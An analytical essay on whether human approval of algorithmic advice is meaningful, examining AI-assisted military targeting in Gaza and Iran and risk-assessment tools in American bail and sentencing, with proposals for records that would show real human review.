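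Governments may promise most freely where nobody can catch them breaking the promise, but secrecy alone doesn't explain which rules they accept. Russia's position in Geneva fits this idea, since it accepts human control as long as each state chooses the form. Yet Russia and the United States have not welcomed a binding rule on autonomous weapons, even though outsiders could seldom prove a breach.

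Coe and Vaynman's inequality suggests that observability matters only when someone is tempted to cheat. Gubrud and Altmann point out that the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers have no compliance measures, yet states regularly respect them. But in the 1970s the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Observability therefore seems to be a poor guide to which promises governments make, but a better guide to which ones they keep when tempted to cheat.

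For now, governments have little temptation to automate nuclear launch decisions. If that changed and one government automated them, its rivals would have no reliable way to find out.

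## Human approval in AI-assisted targeting

Even an inspector who could watch every approval in a targeting room would have to judge which approvals were real decisions and which were nominal. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons mostly don't address this problem, because software that only recommends targets counts as decision support rather than as an autonomous weapon.

### From data to strike

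A planned strike usually involves seven steps: data collection, a score or match, nomination as a target, review, an estimate of civilian deaths (the collateral estimate), approval and the strike. The commander who approves it mostly sees a summary of the earlier steps. If the original data were wrong and the reviewer never looked at them, the summary will not show it.

The most detailed public account of such a chain is *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation by the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. It draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets in Gaza. They described how the army used a system called Lavender against suspected junior militants in the first weeks of the war.

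| Step | What the officers described |
|---|---|
| Data | Surveillance records on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents |
| Score | A rating from 1 to 100 for how likely each person was to be a militant |
| Nomination | Everyone above a threshold, which the army raised or lowered |
| Review | A check that the person was male, for example by listening to the voice |
| Collateral estimate | A fixed limit, at times 15 or 20 civilians for each junior suspect |
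| Approval | Permission to bomb anyone who passed the check, within that limit |
| Strike | An alert when the suspect came home, then usually an unguided bomb |

In this account, people made real decisions, but few of them concerned an individual target. They chose the threshold, accepted a known error rate and set the number of civilians who could be killed in a strike. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the army lowered the threshold on days with too few targets, and he recalled superiors shouting for more. Another officer added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, a decision that affected far more people than a reviewer's rejection of one target would.

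### The figures and the denial

The officers said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each check. At that rate, reviewing everyone would take about 206 hours, which ten officers on eight-hour shifts could finish in three days. The army had found that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, which would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, and B.'s check could catch only the women among them.

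These figures are uncertain, and nobody can calculate from them how many people died because of a wrong match. The 37,000 was a peak that depended on where the army set the threshold, and it is not a count of people bombed or approved for bombing. Twenty seconds is one officer's estimate for one check, and an examination of likely civilian deaths still followed. The 10% comes from a manual check of several hundred names about two weeks into the war. If the sample was 300, chance alone could put the true error rate anywhere between about 6.6% and 13.4%, or 2,400 to 5,000 people. A lower threshold would probably have raised the error rate. The rate also depends on who counts as a Hamas operative, and at times the system marked police and civil defence workers.

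The Israeli military rejects the account. In a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denies using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It says that analysts must examine each target independently and that commanders assess the expected harm to civilians from each strike.

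Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture that is hard to reconcile with part of this denial. In it, the head of an Israeli military intelligence centre for data science and AI described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, and added that people make the final decisions. The lecture is good evidence that the army scored people, but it doesn't confirm what B. said about the reviews.

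Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, they attribute the army's use of Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. Both accounts could be partly right, since a commander who accepts 90% confidence gives reviewers little reason to look further. RUSI, a British defence institute, considers in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that Israel has used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems. Reviewers may habitually fail to examine each target even when written rules require it, and only records of individual reviews would show whether they did so.

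### Maven and the school in Minab

American forces used AI on a similar scale against Iran in 2026. Their main tool, the Maven Smart System built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone footage and intelligence reports. Senior US officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). It supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

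The Iran war began on 28 February, and the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That rate alone doesn't show that anyone rushed, because a hundred teams with ten targets each would have had over two hours per target, and planners had worked on possible targets in Iran for years. But in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) cites former officials who said that the software largely worked as programmed and that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up.

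Staffing is part of the reason. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps with Maven needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A smaller staff also has fewer people who might notice a mistake.

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school, which had its own website by 2026, stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Air Force Times, citing Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, reports that the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

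At least one American analyst had noticed the change years earlier. Investigators found that the military had missed the analyst's note and that its systems did not exchange data, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised by The Decoder. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", staff had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the targeting platform contained alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If that is right, people overrode a useful warning from the software.

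Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the error. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Erfan (2026) summarises the same investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Despite its headline, the article lists overreliance on AI as one of several causes, which also include outdated intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October.

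More review time would probably not, by itself, have prevented the strike on the school in Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Comparing a recent satellite photograph with an older one would have revealed new walls and a separate entrance.

Less is public about targeting staffs in Ukraine and Russia. Ukraine uses systems called Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine sensor data and recommend actions, Kahn and colleagues report, and its rules require a person to verify each target. How long that person takes and how often they reject a target are not publicly known. For Russia, the best evidence concerns drones like the one that hit Zaporizhzhia. Apparently nobody approved that drone's final target.

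### Experiments on accepting a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how readily people accept a machine's advice. The study surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. After five practice rounds, each participant had to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion that was randomly right or wrong, and the participant could switch answers. The survey described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

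Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. People also switched more often in harder rounds and if they had done badly during practice.

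Switching is not always automation bias, because a person who replaces a wrong answer with the machine's correct one has used the machine well. The effects are also modest, and the main statistical model explains only about 2% of the variation in switching.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of them and the comparison group in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right; when it was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8% and 18%. Both groups rejected correct advice much more often, in 44% and 45% of rounds.

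This is encouraging but limited evidence that military training helps. The public took the survey three years before the cadets did, when fewer people had used AI, and the cadets were under no pressure to find more targets during their 12-minute exercise. The experiment also tested only whether people follow bad advice, not whether they fail to act when the machine gives no alert.

B.'s account of Lavender may not describe automation bias, because the officers in it skipped checks under a policy. Kahn and colleagues also distinguish automation bias from following a policy. If an army's procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, and training individual officers to be sceptical won't correct the problem.

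More accurate software can make the reviewer's job harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from over-relying on automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who checks 50 names a day will meet about five mistakes a day if the software is wrong 10% of the time. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time, the officer will meet only about one every 20 days, and few people stay alert for something that rare.

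### What would make an approval real

How much time a reviewer needs depends on the target. Staff can check a building months before a war because it doesn't move, but a missile launcher may drive away within minutes. Spending an hour on each of Lavender's 37,000 suspects would have slowed the bombing considerably, but a hundred analysts working ten hours a day could have done it in 37 days.

Judging from Minab, a reviewer probably needs independent information more than time. The reviewer should have evidence that did not go into the recommendation, and ideally should form a view before seeing the score. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs prompt people to verify the output, while simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust. After Minab, US Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according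 to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). That could help if the software compares old records with new images, but a second program reading the same outdated database would repeat the mistake.

The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse approval without asking permission or being punished for it. Abraham's sources said that officers had to treat Lavender's output essentially as an order. Under such a policy, a reviewer has no real choice, even with good evidence and enough time to consider it.

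An army can test these conditions by recording how often reviewers refuse the software's nominations. Suppose 10% of nominations are wrong and reviewers refuse 1% of all nominations. Even if every refusal is correct, nine out of ten mistakes get through. A low refusal rate could also mean that the software is very good, so the army would need a separate estimate of the error rate, for example from thoroughly re-examining a random sample. It could also plant false targets in exercises, much as airport security services project images of weapons onto baggage scans to keep screeners alert. Neither of the two main standards for lethal force, appropriate human judgment and meaningful human control, specifies such a record.

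### Human error and misplaced blame

People also choose wrong targets without AI. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because analysts had the wrong address for a Yugoslav military agency and their databases did not show that the embassy was there. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago".

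This is a good reason to compare a staff that uses AI with one that doesn't, instead of with a perfect one. But the comparison has to include the number of strikes as well as the error rate. A staff that attacks 100 targets and is wrong about 10% of them makes 10 mistakes. If software halves the error rate but lets the staff attack 1,000 targets, the staff makes 50 mistakes. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. One campaign is not conclusive, since commanders may have changed their tactics at the same time.

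After a wrongful strike, the person who approved it is the easiest to blame. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab, EconoTimes reports. He is probably right, but that is little evidence of who was at fault. According to the published accounts, other people had missed the analyst's note, left the systems unconnected and cut the staff who worked on protecting civilians. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

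Blame should depend on what each person could have known and changed. An officer who saw a playground in the photograph and approved the strike anyway should bear some of the blame. But if Abraham's sources are right, the people most responsible for Lavender's mistakes are those who set the threshold and the limit on civilian deaths and dropped the fuller checks. An army that records who approved each strike could just as easily record who made those choices, when, and on what evidence.

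## Human approval in bail and sentencing

Courts provide much better evidence about human approval than armies do. Judges decide thousands of similar cases, clerks record the results, and chance sometimes determines which judge hears a case or whether that judge sees an algorithm's score. Researchers have used these records and this element of chance to measure how much an algorithm's advice changes judges' decisions. Nearly all of the studies concern American courts, and most of the algorithms are simple checklists that add up points for facts such as age and previous convictions.

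### Agreement and reliance

A judge and an algorithm use many of the same facts, so the judge's decisions would often match the algorithm's recommendations even if the judge never saw them. A judge who follows 90% of the recommendations has therefore not necessarily stopped deciding.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Would agree with the recommendation without seeing it | 88 | 60 |
| Agrees after seeing it | 90 | 90 |
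| Net change due to the recommendation | 2 | 30 |

Judge B relies on the algorithm far more than Judge A, even though they follow its advice equally often. To detect the difference, a court has to know what each judge would have decided without the advice.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that tested this. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated a score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for people who had just been arrested, but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. The PSA uses age and nine facts about criminal history to rate the risk that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then recommends either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. The judge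 also had a police affidavit and sometimes heard about the person's job or family.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the first results, which cover 1,891 cases. The judge's decisions matched 69.9% of the recommendations the judge had not seen and 75.5% of those the judge had seen. Most of the agreement therefore did not come from relying on the recommendations. Seeing them removed about six of the roughly 30 disagreements that would otherwise have occurred in every 100 cases.

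Imai and colleagues had reported little overall effect on the judge's decisions, which is consistent with this finding because the changes went in opposite directions and cancelled out. Where the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 52% of cases after seeing the recommendation and 43% without it. Where the PSA recommended release on a promise, the judge imposed cash bail in 11% of cases after seeing the recommendation and 15% without it. The overall share of people who got cash bail stayed at about 25%.

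The judge's error rate was about the same with and without the PSA's advice. An error in this trial means requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or releasing someone on a promise who then did not behave well. The PSA alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who did not need it. Llama 3, a language model that Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the same facts, would also have done worse than the judge, though it is far weaker than current models.

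The Dane County judge was clearly still making the decisions. However, the trial covered only one judge, according to Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), and other judges may behave differently. The journal version by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) still used interim data.

### Following a recommendation for cover

In Kentucky, judges set bail by telephone within a few minutes, after a court officer described the case. The officer could tell them whether a checklist rated the defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money from anyone rated low or moderate risk, but left the ratings unchanged.

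In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 bail decisions from 2011 to 2013 and compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, which got no recommendation. Judges chose not to require money about 50% more often in the low- and moderate-risk cases after the law began requiring them to consider the risk ratings. Some of that rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored the ratings. Albright estimates that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases, and attributes a 30–40% rise in decisions not to require money in borderline cases to the recommendation alone.

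The recommendation contained no new facts about the defendant. Albright argues that it influenced judges by reducing the blame they would face for mistakes. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the legislature recommended it. This differs from the automation bias that armies worry about, because the judge does not have to believe the algorithm is right. The result in Kentucky was what the legislature wanted, but a judge who follows good advice to avoid blame has the same reason to follow bad advice. Judges could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", so paperwork is unlikely to have deterred them from doing so.

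Judges' behavior around elections supports this explanation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the number of defendants who missed court or were arrested again changed little. An election does not make an algorithm more accurate, so the judges were probably protecting themselves.

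### Disregarding the advice

The Kentucky reform also shows judges ignoring recommendations. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* calculates that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%. This is compatible with Albright's much larger effect because Albright counted decisions not to require money, while the society counted people who got out of jail, some of whom would otherwise have paid for their release.

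Virginia's judges were similarly selective about sentencing advice. In July 2002 the state introduced a checklist for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences whose sentencing guidelines called for jail or prison. It recommended a lighter alternative, such as probation, for roughly the lowest-risk quarter. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges followed this recommendation in only 44% of cases.

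The scores did affect sentences. People who narrowly missed the recommendation were six percentage points more likely to be locked up than people who narrowly received it, and their sentences were about 23% longer. But judges became harsher towards people who did not get the recommendation, so the incarceration rate did not fall. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

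For sex offenders, Virginia used a separate score that could only raise the recommended maximum sentence. After the state introduced it, people convicted of rape were five percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 24% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency, as the recommendation did in Kentucky. If so, the judges were relying on the score in a way its designers had not intended.

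Judges sometimes disregarded the scores deliberately. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score for nonviolent offenders, while five or more previous incarcerations added only nine. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy, and they were often lenient with young defendants despite high scores. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strictly following the algorithm would have reduced incarceration but increased sentences for the young. The algorithm predicted reoffending, but judges also had to decide what punishment a person deserved.

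Other judges hardly look at the scores. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) summarises fieldwork in which court staff had mixed opinions of the scores and used them to varying degrees. Dasha Pruss, who interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania for a 2023 study, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's new sentencing score. Judges who never read the score are making the decision themselves, but their court misleads the public if it describes their sentences as informed by data.

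### Whether overrides improve decisions

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The conditions seem ideal for nominal approval because judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video, generally lasted less than five minutes and typically involved no questions from the judge.

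NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) found that judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. The judges still relied on the advice to some extent, because the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

Most overrides led to worse outcomes. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that neither could look better just by detaining more people. The share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges, an increase of about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. These figures are less certain than a direct count because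 the researchers had to estimate how detained people would have behaved by extrapolating from similar people whom other judges had released.

The remaining tenth of the judges beat the algorithm. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay, none of which the algorithm considered. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also became less willing to release low-risk defendants after hearing that an unrelated person had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

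The algorithm did worse than the judge in Dane County, which seems to contradict this. The results differ partly because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. The Dane County trial also tested the cutoff that the algorithm's designers had set for cash bail. James Greiner, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that this cutoff seemed too harsh, which recalibration could fix. A judge may therefore be a useful check on a badly set cutoff without being good at spotting individual defendants whose risk the algorithm got wrong.

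### Uneven overrides

A recommendation that helps every group can still create or widen a disparity if judges follow it more often for some people than for others. Suppose 100 white and 100 black defendants have the same low score, and judges at first require money bail from 60 in each group. After a new recommendation, they drop the requirement for 30 of the white defendants but only 20 of the black ones. Both groups are better off, but judges now require money bail from 30 white defendants and 40 black defendants, even though the score and the recommendation treat the groups the same.

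The Intercept (2020) reported on a 2019 study by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. Earlier bail studies had found an increase in racial disparity, and Stevenson and Doleac attribute most of it to regional differences in how far judges adopted the risk scores. The gap across a state can therefore grow even if every judge treats black and white defendants alike, provided the judges who follow the advice work in whiter areas.

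Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities across Virginia as a whole, but disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the risk scores. Black defendants there had higher scores on average, and judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores.

Judges' overrides can also narrow a gap between groups. The Virginia score made defendants under 23 four percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones, but the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. A court therefore can't assume that either more or less discretion will make its decisions fairer.

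### Judges and language models

A language model can give a judge a complete argument, which may be more persuasive than a numerical score. Recent experiments have compared models with judges but have not tested judges who use them. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o applied precedent and, unlike the judges, was not influenced by sympathy for the defendant. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports that two other models, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1, followed the law in only half of their decisions, less often than judges did. All three models are much less capable than current ones.

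A similar experiment could measure how much judges rely on drafts. Researchers could give some judges only the case, others the case and a draft upholding the lower court, and the rest the case and an equally good draft reversing it. If the rulings tended to match the drafts, the judges would be relying on them, even if they had checked the citations carefully.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

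Rules that keep a judge in charge are usually based on the assumption that the judge will catch the algorithm's mistakes. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, disputed that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which reviewed 41 such policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that they accept bad advice as well as override good advice.

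He also argued that the requirement can do harm by making a flawed tool seem safe. A government can adopt a score it could not otherwise defend, and answer critics by saying that a person makes the final decision. When the tool fails, that person gets the blame instead of the officials who chose it. *Loomis* fits this description fairly well, since the Wisconsin court accepted a secret formula partly because judges kept their discretion. Albright's findings suggest that the recommendation also shields the judge from blame, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for a bad decision.

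The main reply is that judges with discretion still catch errors that a score makes. A checklist that counts missed court dates does not show that a defendant was in hospital on one of them. The judge in Dane County spared many people cash bail they did not need, and the best judges in the mid-Atlantic city made good use of facts outside the score. But most judges there did not, so a court that relies on discretion should have evidence that its own judges catch such errors.

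Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. This seems right, and judges could keep their discretion. But the process would be slow, and the differences between Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city suggest that evidence from one court may not apply to another.

### What a court would have to record

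A signed ruling is not enough to show that approval was more than nominal. A court would also need to keep:

- the judge's provisional decision, which the software stores before it reveals the recommendation;
- what the judge then saw, including evidence from outside the tool, and how long the judge spent on it;
- the final decision, with a reason whether or not the judge followed the recommendation;
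- what the defendant did afterwards, along with the score, age and race, so that analysts can compare overrides for similar people.

Virginia required judges to explain in writing any sentence outside the state's guidelines. But for a low-risk defendant the guidelines allowed both the usual jail term and the lighter alternative, so a judge could reject a recommendation for the alternative without giving a reason.

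Provisional decisions are imperfect evidence, because a judge may enter one carelessly or stick to it out of pride. A court could instead hide the recommendation in randomly chosen cases, as Dane County did. That method measures average reliance, so it can't show whether the judge decided a particular case. It also needs many cases. The Dane County researchers had 1,891 and measured the 5.6-point change in agreement with a standard error of two points. For a judge with 200 cases a year, the standard error would be about six points, too large to detect a change of that size. A court would therefore need much longer to show that any one judge still decides than to show it for its judges as a group.

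The records would also have to start before the case reaches the judge. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and many of those pleas followed negotiations with a prosecutor who could already see the score. If the prosecutor relied on the score to propose a sentence and the judge approved the deal, the judge may have adopted the algorithm's advice without looking at it.
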